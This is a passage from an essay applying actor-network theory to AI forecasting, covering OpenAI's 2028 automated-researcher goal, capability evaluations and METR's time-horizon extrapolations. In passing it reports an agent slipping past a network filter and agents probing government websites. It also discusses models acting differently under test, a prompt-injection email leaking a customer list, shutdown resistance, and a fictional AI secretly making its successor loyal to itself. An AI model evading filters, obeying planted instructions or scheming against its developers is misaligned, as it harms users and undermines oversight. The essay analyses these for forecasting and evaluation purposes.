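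Computing power and staffing are well documented. She could follow how OpenAI divides its chips between research and paying customers, whom it hires, and which jobs people stop doing because the intern does them. The deadline can also be traced through records, especially when something threatens it. Later in September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this followed an incident in which an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A researcher on the spot could look into both accounts and watch whether the people responsible for the 2028 date begin to move it. In both accounts, the behaviour of existing AI systems interrupted work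 on future ones, much as the catalysts interrupted the plans for the electric car.

She could also ask the critics, before the date arrives, which results would change their minds. One critic, for example, may want a discovery that outside scientists have checked. Recording these standards now is much easier than reconstructing them after OpenAI has announced a success.

None of this would tell her whether the finished system would choose worthwhile problems, notice its own mistakes or report a failed experiment honestly. Tests of the intern cannot settle this, just as the behaviour of the Japanese scallops could not settle what the French ones would do. The engineers cannot tell her either, because they probably have not yet made some of the decisions that will shape the system's behaviour. She could copy Latour and give the automated researcher a voice, drawn from what people have already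 done in its name, but she would be inventing anything it "said" about its conduct in 2028.

However, unlike someone writing about a finished case, she could write down her predictions before March 2028, along with the observations behind them, and ask people who have only read the announcements to do the same. If researchers did this for many projects and those who had done fieldwork predicted more accurately than those who had not, that would be some evidence that following the actors helps with prediction.

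## Actors without hidden potential

Nobody can yet say how OpenAI's automated researcher will behave. This may be only because there is too little evidence, in which case more fieldwork might help. But on the metaphysical reading of actor-network theory, a thing is nothing beyond what it does, so there may be no facts about an unbuilt system to discover.

### Four principles

*Irreductions*, in *The Pasteurization of France* (Latour, 1988), is Latour's most systematic statement of this metaphysics. He offers its principles for use on cases other than Pasteur's. He assumes that everything takes part in a relation of forces, and adds that he has no idea yet what a force is.

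In the treatise, Latour describes how it began. He was teaching in the French provinces in the winter of 1972 when he pulled over on the road from Dijon to Gray, sick of people who explain the whole world by one favoured part of it. He lists Christians, Hegelians, engineers and painters among them. He told himself that nothing can be reduced to anything else.

In *Prince of Networks* (2009), the philosopher Graham Harman took *Irreductions* as the key to Latour's thought and found four principles in it. First, all actors are equally real, so an atom has no more reality than a bank or the 1976 Winter Olympics, though it may last longer. Second, no actor is in itself reducible or irreducible to another. A historian may try to explain the First World War by railway timetables, but she has to show each step from the timetables to the fighting, and she may fail. Third, actors affect one another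 only through translation. Stalin's order to encircle the enemy at Stalingrad reached the front only after staff officers had turned it into maps and local commanders had explained it to their own men. Fourth, actors gain strength from their allies and have no store of it within themselves. Gregor Mendel's papers on heredity stayed weak while nobody read them.

Latour may not have defended every part of the position described below, which he published and Harman sharpened. He told Harman in 2005 that any argument about his philosophy had to start with *Irreductions*, but that he was not sure how much of it he still believed. Maniglier, in *A metaphysical turn?*, objects that Harman turns methodological terms into a general theory of what exists, whereas Latour's later work treats the network as one "mode of existence" among others.

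### Nothing in reserve

Harman thinks the four principles rest on a single idea, that every actor is entirely concrete. In *Irreductions*, an actor is the whole of its features and dealings at a given moment, with nothing underneath them, and each moment happens only once. People usually separate a thing from its circumstances, and say a man is the same man after he changes his shirt or crosses the room. Strictly speaking, if actors are entirely concrete, a dog that lives for ten years is a series of closely related actors, each succeeding the last.

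This is why Harman calls Latour an actualist. He takes the word from Roy Bhaskar and Manuel DeLanda, who use it as a criticism, but he means it as a compliment. The Web Site for Critical Realism defines actualism more narrowly, as the reduction of causal laws to patterns of events. That definition does not quite fit Latour, who sees little need for causal laws, but he too refuses to posit powers behind events.

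*Irreductions* treats talk of potential as a way to claim a result without doing the work that produces it. Latour writes that producing possibilities is "as costly, local, and down to earth as making special steels or lasers". Harman illustrates this with the atomic bomb, which came about when Robert Oppenheimer helped to bring together uranium, metallurgists, government money, security guards and much else. The bomb was not already present as a potential in the French physicist Frédéric Joliot, who studied nuclear chain reactions, or even in Oppenheimer. By the same reasoning, an actualist will deny that tomorrow's AI is already present as a potential in today's models, even if today's models help to build it.

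### The pendulum

In Latour's 2005 dialogue, the professor doubts that a company obeys anything like Galileo's law of the pendulum, and he argues that the student should not want such a law. Someone who knows Galileo's law need not look at an actual pendulum, small disturbances aside, so the professor concludes that the pendulum adds nothing. Its swing only realises a potential already contained in the law. If the engineers and executives the student describes were like that, they would only pass on a force from elsewhere, and he would have done better to go straight to the cause. The professor denies that such things are actors at all, because an actor is something that nothing else could replace.

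The professor is deciding what counts as an "actor", which gives no reason to doubt Galileo's law. A clockmaker who relies on the law will still get a good clock. The passage also doesn't show that AI systems are unpredictable. If someone found a law that predicted a model's output without running the model, the professor would have to call the model an intermediary, but he would have no grounds for calling the law false.

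The professor contrasts actors that realise potentials with actors that make something virtual actual, and credits the contrast to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. In Deleuze's usage, a possible thing is just like the real one except that it does not exist, so realising it is like building a house exactly to plan. Something virtual is already real but does not resemble what it becomes, so making it actual takes invention. A mathematical problem, for example, is real before anyone solves it but does not resemble its solution.

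A forecaster who believes that present models already contain an automated researcher, and that more computing power will bring it out, is treating the work of AI developers as the realisation of a potential. If she believes only that developers face a real problem, such as how to get a model to choose good experiments, she can expect them to solve it without claiming to know what the solution will be like. This distinction is useful, but it is not clear that Latour can draw it. Harman thinks the virtual has the same fault as the potential, because both explain change by something other than actual things. Latour mentions Deleuze only in a parenthesis.

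### From actualism to silence

A reader who accepts the metaphysics can now argue as follows:

1. An actor is nothing beyond its relations.
2. An unbuilt system has none of the relations that would make it up.
3. So there is no fact yet about what it would do.

The rule about traces limits what a researcher may write, but this argument is about the world, so it would apply equally to an engineer who does not know Latour's work.

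Its second premise is true of only some unbuilt systems. A system in development already has many of its parts, and its engineers run early versions every day. Latour holds elsewhere that things exist by degrees, and on that view such a system could count as partly real. A planned system has a project around it, as Aramis did, but no dealings of its own with users or machines. The premise is wholly true of superintelligence, because authors, readers and donors have relations only with the idea of it.

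The conclusion is also compatible with predicting what will happen. It rules out only the idea that an unbuilt system already has a character that settles what it would do. A storm that will reach Brittany next week has no relations today either, but a forecaster can predict it from the sea temperatures and air pressures she measures now, without supposing that it already exists in some dormant form.

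An engineer with a scaling curve is in much the same position. Her curve records the performance of actual models. To extend it, she has to assume that the pattern will continue, but she does not have to believe that an unbuilt model has dormant capacities. An actualist can still doubt her assumption, because new engineers, chips and data may each change what they pass on. That doubt is a good reason to widen the forecast's margins of error, but not to refuse to make a forecast.

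The argument is a stronger objection to claims about the nature of a kind of system, such as the claim that any superintelligence would resist being switched off. An actualist will say that no superintelligence exists yet to have such a tendency. Proponents can restate the claim as a conditional: if engineers train a system to pursue a goal, and it can work out that it will fail if switched off, then it will have a reason to resist. An actualist can discuss this version, because it directs attention to training methods and to whether existing systems pursue goals in that sense.

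### Powers that nobody has used

Bhaskar, a British philosopher of science, rejects the opening premise. *A Realist Theory of Science* starts from what experimenters do. A physicist shields her apparatus from draughts, vibration and stray currents so that a single cause will produce a regular result. Outside the laboratory many causes act at once and the regularity usually disappears, yet physicists still use the law there. Bhaskar concludes that a law cannot be just a pattern of events, since the pattern seldom occurs without an experimenter's help. The law describes how a thing tends to act because of what it is made of. He argues that a thing can have such a power and never use it, and that a tendency can be at work without showing in any particular outcome, as when gravity pulls on a leaf while the wind carries it upwards.

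Suppose a bridge has never carried a forty-tonne lorry. Most people would say that the bridge either could or could not carry one, even before any such lorry arrives.

A Latourian might reply that when the bridge's engineer says it could, she is relying on drawings, loading tables, an inspector's report and records of steel samples that a technician pulled apart in a press. All of these are actual, and somebody had to produce each one. Calling the result a "power" adds nothing to them and tempts people to forget the conditions it depends on, such as how recently the inspector looked for rust.

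This account explains how people come to know what a bridge can bear, but it explains less well why the samples are a guide to the bridge. The technician broke other pieces of steel, and those tests are informative only if the steel in the bridge is already like the samples before the lorry comes. A Latourian can accept this, because the likeness is an actual feature of the steel. Harman similarly says that an acorn does not contain an oak but has actual features that start the process leading to one. But an actualist who lets present features support claims about untried conditions has conceded to Bhaskar most of what a forecaster needs, and the remaining dispute is mainly about whether to use the word "power".

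Bhaskar's view does not make superintelligence much easier to reason about. He holds that things have their powers because of their structure, and nobody knows what structure a superintelligence would have. Someone who accepts that powers can exist unexercised can make claims about superintelligence without contradiction, but still needs evidence for those claims.

### How a seated man stands up

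Harman agrees with Latour that there is no such thing as potential, but he objects that Latour equates what is actual with what is related. This objection goes back to Aristotle's attack on the Megarians, an ancient school who held that a thing can do only what it is doing at the time. Aristotle replied that a builder would then lose the ability to build whenever he rested, and that a seated man could never stand up.

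In Harman's version, he gives up his post as a professor in Cairo and becomes a carpenter in Iowa. He survives the loss of most of his relations in Cairo, so there must be more to him than those relations. Harman therefore separates a thing's components, such as the organs he needs to live, from its allies, such as the colleagues he can live without. Similarly, hundreds of new observers looking at a house from new angles would add relations without producing a new one, and the house would still keep the rain out whoever was looking.

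A Latourian can say that the seated man gets up with the help of other actors. Nerves excite his muscles, the muscles shift his weight, and the floor supports him. He needs no hidden potential because other actors were already involved in his sitting. Another reply draws on Maniglier, who describes being, in Latour's work, as a process that is never wholly given. Harman takes the man's relations at one instant and asks how they could become those of the next. If the relations are already changing, the man has no fixed state to leave.

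But Harman's objection is harder to dismiss because Latour describes "plasma", the unknown remainder he invokes to explain sudden upheavals, as a reserve. Foster (2011), in *Ontologies without Metaphysics*, explains that Harman uses this against Latour, arguing that if new phenomena keep appearing, things must have something in reserve beyond their present relations. Latour may be conceding less than that, since he calls the plasma unknown and does not place a share of it inside each thing. Foster also reports that when they debated at the London School of Economics in 2008, Latour seemed surprisingly indifferent to the argument that his work needed a metaphysics like Harman's.

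The Latourian replies explain how a thing can change, but not what stays the same when it does. For example, a developer can take an AI model's weights, the numbers adjusted by training, out of a chat service and use them in a programming tool. The users, instructions and surrounding software all change. If the model had been only its relations in the chat service, the developer would have had nothing to move. A Latourian can correctly answer that the relations among the weights move with the file, but this amounts to accepting Harman's distinction between components and allies. Harman seems to be right here, although components and allies are not always easy to tell apart. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may be a component of the product but only an ally of the model.

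Harman's view is of little use to forecasters. He holds that no set of relations fully reveals an object, which is a reason to expect surprises from existing models but provides no facts about a model that nobody has made.

### A model in a situation it has never met

Suppose a company uses a model to answer its customers' emails. In training and in use, the model has never received an email with a hidden instruction to send out the company's customer list. An engineer says the model would follow such an instruction. On the metaphysical reading, it is unclear whether her statement can be true before anyone has tried it.

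*Irreductions*, read strictly, suggests that it cannot, since obeying such an email is not among the model's relations. But the weights the engineer is talking about already exist, and so do the mail software and the permissions that allow the model to send files. Running the model is a calculation, and if the operators turn off the settings that add randomness to its output, a particular email leads to one answer. Two laboratories that used the same model file on identical equipment should get the same result. It would be odd to say that there was no fact about that result until one of them ran the model.

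This makes the model look like the student's pendulum, except that Galileo's law lets people predict what a pendulum will do without trying it, and nobody has a general law that does this for a large model. The surest way to find out what the model will do with the email is to carry out the calculation, which is the trial. A Latourian can also point out that it takes a lot of work to make two laboratories' results agree. The laboratories have to copy the file exactly and match their chips and software, because small differences in these can change the output. The professor allows for such work when he says that people can make unique events comparable by standardising them, though he adds that this takes a third actor.

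So the engineer's statement means something before the trial if she says what the trial would be. "It would leak data" is too vague to test. "Given this email, these permissions and these settings, it will send the list" is a claim that a colleague could refute in a few minutes, and it may already be true because of the current weights, software and permissions. An actualist can agree if he counts the model's internal arrangement among its present relations. If he refuses, he has to say that tests never reveal anything about a model and only make it behave in new ways, which makes it hard to see why a developer should test a model before releasing it.

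### What an evaluation supports

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model under fixed conditions to find out what it can do. It is a trial in Latour's sense because the model may succeed or fail, and the testers record which. The professor holds that a study is scientific only if it could have failed. An evaluation should meet the same standard, because testers learn little from tasks that every model passes.

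Testers help produce a model's result by writing its instructions, supplying its tools, setting a time limit and choosing a scoring rule. Latour said that airlines fly and Boeing 747s do not, and by that reasoning the whole assembly solves the task. A success shows that this assembly can do it, but a failure does not rule out that another team could succeed with the same model, using better tools or more attempts. Actualism therefore counts against reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. The claim that a model lacks an ability covers every assembly that anyone might build around it, and testers can try only a few.

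Repeating a test supports a limited inference. Suppose that testers send the email model 1,000 messages with concealed instructions and it obeys none of them. A model that obeys 0.3 per cent of such messages would still pass this test about one time in twenty. The testers therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate just below 0.3 per cent, which would mean nearly 3,000 leaks in a million such messages. The calculation also assumes that the messages the model receives in use resemble those in the test, and an attacker who has read about the test will try to write different ones.

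The test itself may also change what the model does. If a model responds to signs of a test, the testers have learned how it behaves when those signs are present. An actualist would compare this to Latour's man with a gun, who is a different actor from the man without one. A follower of Bhaskar would say that the model had a tendency to behave differently all along and the test conditions kept it from showing. Both have reason to remove the signs and run the test again.

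Latour's study of Pasteur opens with a trial whose result did hold outside the laboratory. On 2 June 1881, people gathered in the village of Pouilly-le-Fort to see whether sheep Pasteur had vaccinated would withstand anthrax better than unvaccinated sheep. He had announced the result in advance, and he was right. An admirer attributed Pasteur's confidence to a law he had established through a long series of experiments with constant results. Latour insists that this account must be false, even though the prediction succeeded. It attributes everything to Pasteur's plan and leaves out the many people who did the work, whose own aims had shifted along the way until those aims led to the village.

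Latour's correction is fair, but the admirer was also right to mention the long series of experiments. Pasteur made his promise after repeated trials, about a disease he had already worked on, and his own team prepared the sheep. AI testers often have to predict from a few sets of tasks how a model will behave when millions of people use it, with tools the testers have never seen. They can narrow the gap by testing in steps that come closer to ordinary use, and the company that deploys the model can keep the permissions and limits under which it passed. The result then supports a prediction about that model under those conditions. If the company later replaces the email model or gives it access to the company's bank account, someone will have to test again.

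## Extending a fact into the future

Latour thinks that established scientific facts need upkeep, much as an AI model's test result does. In *On the Partial Existence of Existing and Non-existing Objects* (2000), he argues that people must work to extend a fact to another place or into the past, and that extending it into the future "may require the same type of labor". If he is right, people could judge a forecast by examining the work behind it, even though what it predicts does not exist.

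### The illness of Ramses II

In 1976 the mummy of Ramses II was flown to Paris. *Paris Match* printed a photograph of French specialists gathered round it on an operating table, with a headline saying that they had come to the rescue of a king who fell ill three thousand years after his death. It was actually the mummy that needed treatment, for a fungus, as Latour admits in a footnote. For the sake of argument, he accepts the diagnosis that the king himself had died of tuberculosis, and asks how this was possible when Robert Koch discovered the bacillus only in 1882. Hardly anyone notices the anachronism in this diagnosis, though every reader would notice it if a historian wrote that Ramses had died of machine-gun fire or a Wall Street crash.

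Latour thinks scientists can extend tuberculosis to ancient Egypt, but only through practical work in the present. Somebody had to fly the mummy of Ramses to a hospital, X-ray the lungs and sterilise the bones with cobalt 60. The resulting diagnosis applies to a death three thousand years ago, but it still depends on surgeons and an X-ray machine in 1976. Latour therefore rejects two other answers. The first is that the bacillus was there all along and the Egyptians had the wrong idea about the disease. Historians call this kind of account "whiggish" because it treats the past as a slow approach to what people know now. The second, which a radical opponent of whiggish history would give, is that Ramses died of whatever the Egyptians thought he died of, and that no modern term can translate it. Latour invents the word "Saodowaoth" for this cause of death.

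Everyone knows that machine guns rust, and that one would be useless in ancient Egypt without bullets, oil and someone who could repair it. Latour thinks facts need support too, from laboratories, instruments and shared standards, and that they seem to hold everywhere once discovered only because people forget this support. Even to check the law of gravity in a particular place, someone has to bring instruments that agree with those in a laboratory. He therefore proposes that historians treat scientific objects like technological projects, which need continual support.

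### Pouchet's flasks

Latour's longer example is a dispute from the 1860s. Félix Pouchet, a naturalist in Rouen, held that living things could arise from lifeless matter, which was called spontaneous generation. Pasteur replied that germs in the air had got into Pouchet's flasks. In the usual telling, spontaneous generation never happened anywhere, and the germs were always everywhere. Latour wants to avoid the words "never", "nowhere", "always" and "everywhere". His view, which he calls relative existence, is that a thing exists to the extent that a network supports it in a given time and place, so it can gain or lose reality, as Aramis did.

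Latour plots this on a chart with two axes. One shows how many elements hold together at a given moment, and the other shows the changes that keep them together. To answer the Academy of Sciences' commissions, Pouchet had to learn Pasteur's laboratory methods. He lost the academy's support anyway and came to depend on provincial scientists and the popular press that opposed the emperor. Meanwhile, Pasteur's germs gained instruments, textbooks, institutions and industries.

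Latour thinks Pasteur's victory still has to be maintained. He repeated the experiments in 1992, and says a clumsy experimenter like himself will still get results that seem to support Pouchet. Microbiologists would call these results contamination, and no journal would publish them as anything else. But he thinks that if a whole generation of technicians lost their skills, it would again be uncertain who had won. Latour takes part in Pasteur's network whenever he eats pasteurised yoghurt or swallows an antibiotic.

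People without those skills could no longer tell who was right, but that does not mean life would start to arise spontaneously in their flasks.

### Whether the bacillus needed the surgeons

Most biologists would make the same point about Ramses. If he had tuberculosis, the bacillus damaged his body whether or not anyone could detect it. Specialists made the diagnosis possible in 1976, but the damage they found was already there when the embalmers wrapped him, and by Latour's own standard that damage is a trace.

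Latour would say that he denies none of this. *Pandora's Hope* opens with a psychologist at a conference in Brazil asking him whether he believes in reality, and he answers, "But of course!" In the essay on Ramses, he gives each year two dimensions. The year 1864 happened once, but people have kept adding to it since, so the 1864 that a historian describes in 1998 contains things nobody could have found in it at the time. He says that this does not involve causes running backwards. His view is sensible as an account of what people can say about a year.

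He goes further, writing that the bacillus has been there all along only since the flight to Paris, and that the germs from Pasteur's laboratory did not exist before 1864, although they had ancestors that resembled them. Read literally, these statements make a disease depend on its diagnosis, and the objection refutes them. It does not refute the more modest claim that nobody can establish what killed Ramses without a great deal of work, and that the answer is only as good as that work. A reader can accept this claim without being an actualist, and it is the one that is useful for forecasts.

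### No mummy from 2028

Extending a fact into the past is in one way easier than extending it into the future. The specialists had the mummy to examine for tuberculosis, and they might have found none, whereas a forecaster has nothing comparable from 2028.

Latour's comparison works best for facts that people already maintain. The forecast that next year's pasteurised milk will be safe depends on dairies that keep heating the milk, inspectors who keep visiting and thermometers that give consistent readings. An outsider can investigate each of these today and learn what would have to go wrong for the milk to be unsafe, though she will not be certain about next year.

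Most forecasts about AI are about things that have never happened before, but many of them extend a series of measurements, as an engineer does with a scaling curve. If this year's tests measure something different from last year's, extending the trend means very little. These forecasts are therefore only as reliable as the measurements and standards they depend on.

Even a sound chain is not enough to support a prediction. Suppose a girl is 150 centimetres tall on her twelfth birthday and has been growing 6 centimetres a year. Her parents may have measured her perfectly, but if they assume she will keep growing at that rate, they will wrongly predict that she will be three metres tall at thirty-seven.

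### When Callon expects prediction to work

In "Techno-economic networks and irreversibility", a chapter in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), Callon suggests when people can rely on a pattern to continue. The chapter is about the mixtures of people, machines, documents and money through which companies and laboratories develop and sell things.

Some of these networks are more convergent than others, meaning that their members' activities fit together better. In a convergent network, a salesperson with an angry customer knows at once which engineer to call. Networks also differ in how irreversible they are. Callon measures this by how hard it has become to return to a point when the present arrangement was one option among several, and by how much the arrangement shapes what people do next. Standards do much to make a network irreversible. For example, once every appliance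 in a country has the same plug, a manufacturer has little choice about which sockets to make.

Callon thinks people can also calculate where standards set numbers. In his example from the computer industry of the time, a machine reaching 10 megahertz would open up the market for desktop publishing, at a price of over $10,000. He concludes that the actors' behaviour in a strongly convergent and irreversible network is "known and predictable". In a loose network where arrangements keep changing, he says "it is better just to tell a story", with every detail included. So Callon does not object to prediction in general, and a researcher's method should depend on the state of the network she is studying.

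This advice is harder to use in advance than it looks, since a network may look settled only because nothing has tested it yet. Callon says that irreversibility can be measured only when somebody challenges an arrangement, and that every arrangement is reversible in principle. Markets and whole industries sometimes collapse. He mentions the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which people could treat as a black box until its fallout reached sheep in Wales.

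An unsettled network can also produce regular results overall. A life insurer cannot predict which of its customers will die this year, but it can estimate fairly well how many will. AI development resembles the networks that Callon recommends describing with a story, since companies keep changing their methods, staff and suppliers, and sometimes stop training models altogether. Yet one measure of what their models can do grew quite steadily for six years. A researcher who followed Callon's advice would have overlooked that trend. The advice does give her a reason to doubt that the trend will last, because no standard requires anyone to keep it going.

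### METR's time horizon, link by link

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It does not measure how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

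The chain begins with the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR chooses tasks that need no outside knowledge of a project and that a computer can score. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take eight hours or longer, up from 14. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025. Because the topics were public, a developer could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Someone replied that single measurements are noisy, but that the conclusion rests on six years of data and on similar trends elsewhere. This is a good defence of the trend, but a weaker defence of an extrapolation, which has to start from a particular measurement.

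The kind of task matters even more. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

METR then has to find out how long the tasks take people. According to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models, it pays contractors with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow person counts for less. The contractors are new to each task, so METR thinks they probably take longer than someone doing similar work in a familiar job. For some tasks it has no reliable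 timings, so it uses experts' estimates.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that errors in these times probably make the most capable models look better than they are. One rough correction would lower those models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent.

To get from timings to a horizon, METR runs a model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. It then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is roughly

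*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The smooth curve hides a good deal of variety. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

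The fitting can also go wrong. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops a curve from following quirks in the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, although the models themselves had not changed.

The curve also assumes that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time they require doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by fitting a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes of human time, and rises steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's January table gives GPT-4, released in March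 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, a horizon of one hour. The leading systems crossed almost all of the easier range between those two releases, so part of the fast growth in that period may be due more to how the horizon is measured than to improvement in the models.

### When a model might do a month's work

The next link is the doubling time. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months. The 89-day figure predates the March correction, which lowered recent values, so it is probably a little too short.

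A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Anthropic's post puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. To reach 167 hours, the horizon has to double log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, times. That takes 338 days if it doubles every 89 days, a little over 15 months if it doubles every four months, and 745 days if it doubles every 196 days. The table gives the resulting dates, counted from mid-February 2026, along with the dates if the true starting value was 30 or 60 per cent lower. METR gives 30 per cent as its rough estimate of the effect of errors in human timings and 60 per cent as its upper limit.

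| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 8.4 hours | Starting from 4.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2027 | October 2027 |
| 196 days | About 1 March 2028 | June 2028 | November 2028 |

The doubling time affects the date most. Going from the shortest to the longest moves the date by more than thirteen months, while the largest error in the starting value moves it by four to nine. Anyone arguing about the date should therefore focus mainly on whether the growth since 2024 will continue.

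METR's data cannot settle whether the growth will level off. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the years from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, and it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and METR says that small differences in the data would give wildly different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

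The extrapolation also almost immediately goes beyond what METR can reliably measure. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A 12-hour horizon would pass that limit before doubling once, and the target of 167 hours is about ten times the limit.

In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design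 new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer than when the task is to choose a new research direction.

Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but a 40-hour horizon measured on them would not be directly comparable with the 12-hour horizon in the table. METR would have to test some of the same models on both the old and new tasks to find out how much of the difference comes from the change in tasks.

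The link between METR's tasks and ordinary work may be the weakest. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI released about work inside the company. He reports that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but they concern the work that people want to predict. A manager who reads "May 2027" in the table should also remember that a model with a 167-hour horizon would fail at half of tasks of that length.

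### Whether this is weighing, and whose method it is

Going through the chain in this way amounts to weighing a forecast. The chain gives fairly good support to the claim that models will complete longer well-specified software tasks in 2027 than in early 2026. It gives weak support to any particular date for reaching a 167-hour horizon, and weaker support to the claim that a model with that horizon will do a month of an engineer's job.

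Little of this needs actor-network theory. METR found many of the weaknesses itself, and Fithian found another with ordinary statistics. The judgement that a 60 per cent error matters less than the doubling time came from arithmetic. A researcher who followed the actors through METR's offices might notice a weak link that outsiders had missed, as the sociologist did in the weather service. But she would need a standard from statistics or engineering to say how much that link weakened the forecast.

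Latour's comparison does draw attention to upkeep. Before anyone can report a 167-hour horizon, METR or someone else will have to write tasks of that length and find people to do them. If three people each complete one such task, that is already about 500 hours of paid work, and a useful collection needs many tasks. Specialists in measurement would say the same, but people reading a chart seldom consider that someone has to pay to extend the line.

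Taken literally, though, relative existence would mislead her here, as it did with Ramses. If nobody paid for the tasks, there would be no 167-hour measurement, but a model might still be doing month-long jobs.

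## Forecasts as actors in the present

A manager who concludes from METR's chart that AI will do a month of an engineer's work by May 2027 may stop hiring junior engineers now. Even if she is wrong about the date, the applicants she turns away don't get the job. Her forecast counts as an actor because it has changed what happened and left a trace in a hiring plan. A drawing of an unbuilt speed bump can be one in the same way.

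In *Contested Futures* (2000), the sociologists Nik Brown, Brian Rappert and Andrew Webster proposed that researchers look at the future instead of into it. For AI, this means asking who is making claims about 2028 now, what they want and how other people respond, instead of asking what AI will do in 2028. The book belongs to the sociology of expectations, the study of how hopes and fears about a technology affect the people who develop it, pay for it or try to stop it.

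### From a promise to a requirement

Harro van Lente, an early contributor to the field, worked out how a promise becomes a requirement. Belsunces describes the process in *Sociotechnical Fictions*, an article that combines this research with actor-network theory. Somebody sees a technical opportunity and promises what will come of it, and the promise circulates among investors, engineers and possible partners. If enough of them accept it, they start to plan, assuming that someone will keep it. Investors and institutions set up a protected space for the work, and engineers translate the promised scenario into technical choices. By then, the engineers have to do what they once said they could do.

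OpenAI's target of March 2028 could follow this course. A team that receives chips because of the target will have to show its managers results by particular dates. The requirement can also apply to people who never believed the promise. A manager at a rival company may think the date is absurd but still have to give her investors a target of her own.

The economic sociologist Jens Beckert, whose work Belsunces draws on, explains that investors rely on such promises because nobody can calculate the return on a technology that does not exist. If many of them use the same story about the technology, their decisions fit together, which can help bring it about.

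The general term for this is performativity, the way a statement about the world helps to bring about or prevent what it states. The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the idea for cases such as a wedding, where the right person marries a couple by declaring them married. Forecasts are much weaker, since other people have to act on them and may fail.

Belsunces's example of the metaverse shows that a promise can attract wide commitment even if it is not kept. The idea of a single immersive virtual world came from Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*. When Meta launched its virtual-reality platform at the end of 2021, investors, governments, engineers and artists all committed themselves to the idea, some for fear of missing out. Belsunces notes that, as of 2025, Meta had not delivered what Mark Zuckerberg promised.

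Belsunces calls ideas like the metaverse "sociotechnical fictions". People inside a technology project rely on them, usually without recognising them as fiction. They give everyone a common picture of something that does not exist, attract attention, arouse excitement or fear, and make some choices look necessary and others obsolete. Belsunces uses "fiction" to mean that people have to imagine the thing before they can build it, whether or not the project succeeds. The word is a little misleading, because it suggests that the forecast is false.

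### The figure and the system it depicts

The "figure" of a future AI is the character that appears in texts, plans and conversations about it, as distinct from the AI system itself. One example is Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In the story, Agent-4 has the job of building its successor and sets out to make that successor loyal to itself rather than to the company that developed it.

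Agent-4 has never run on a computer, but it has affected how some real models were tested. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 turn the passage into a test question, which asks an AI whether it would train its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly to follow its own. They then put the question to several other models. A researcher could trace Agent-4 step by step from the scenario to the test results.

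On the descriptive reading of actor-network theory, a researcher may write about Agent-4 because the professor in Latour's dialogue lets his student describe a fictional character. On the metaphysical reading, Agent-4 exists through its relations with its authors, its readers and the people who built the test. Belsunces reports that Latour later gave "beings of fiction" their own mode of existence.

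Neither reading makes an actor of the system that the figure depicts. If Kokotajlo and his colleagues rewrote the story so that Agent-4 obeyed the company, the figure would change, but the prospects for real systems would stay much the same. People can also circulate incompatible figures at the same time. Stories in which a superintelligence cures every disease have many readers, and so do stories in which one kills everybody.

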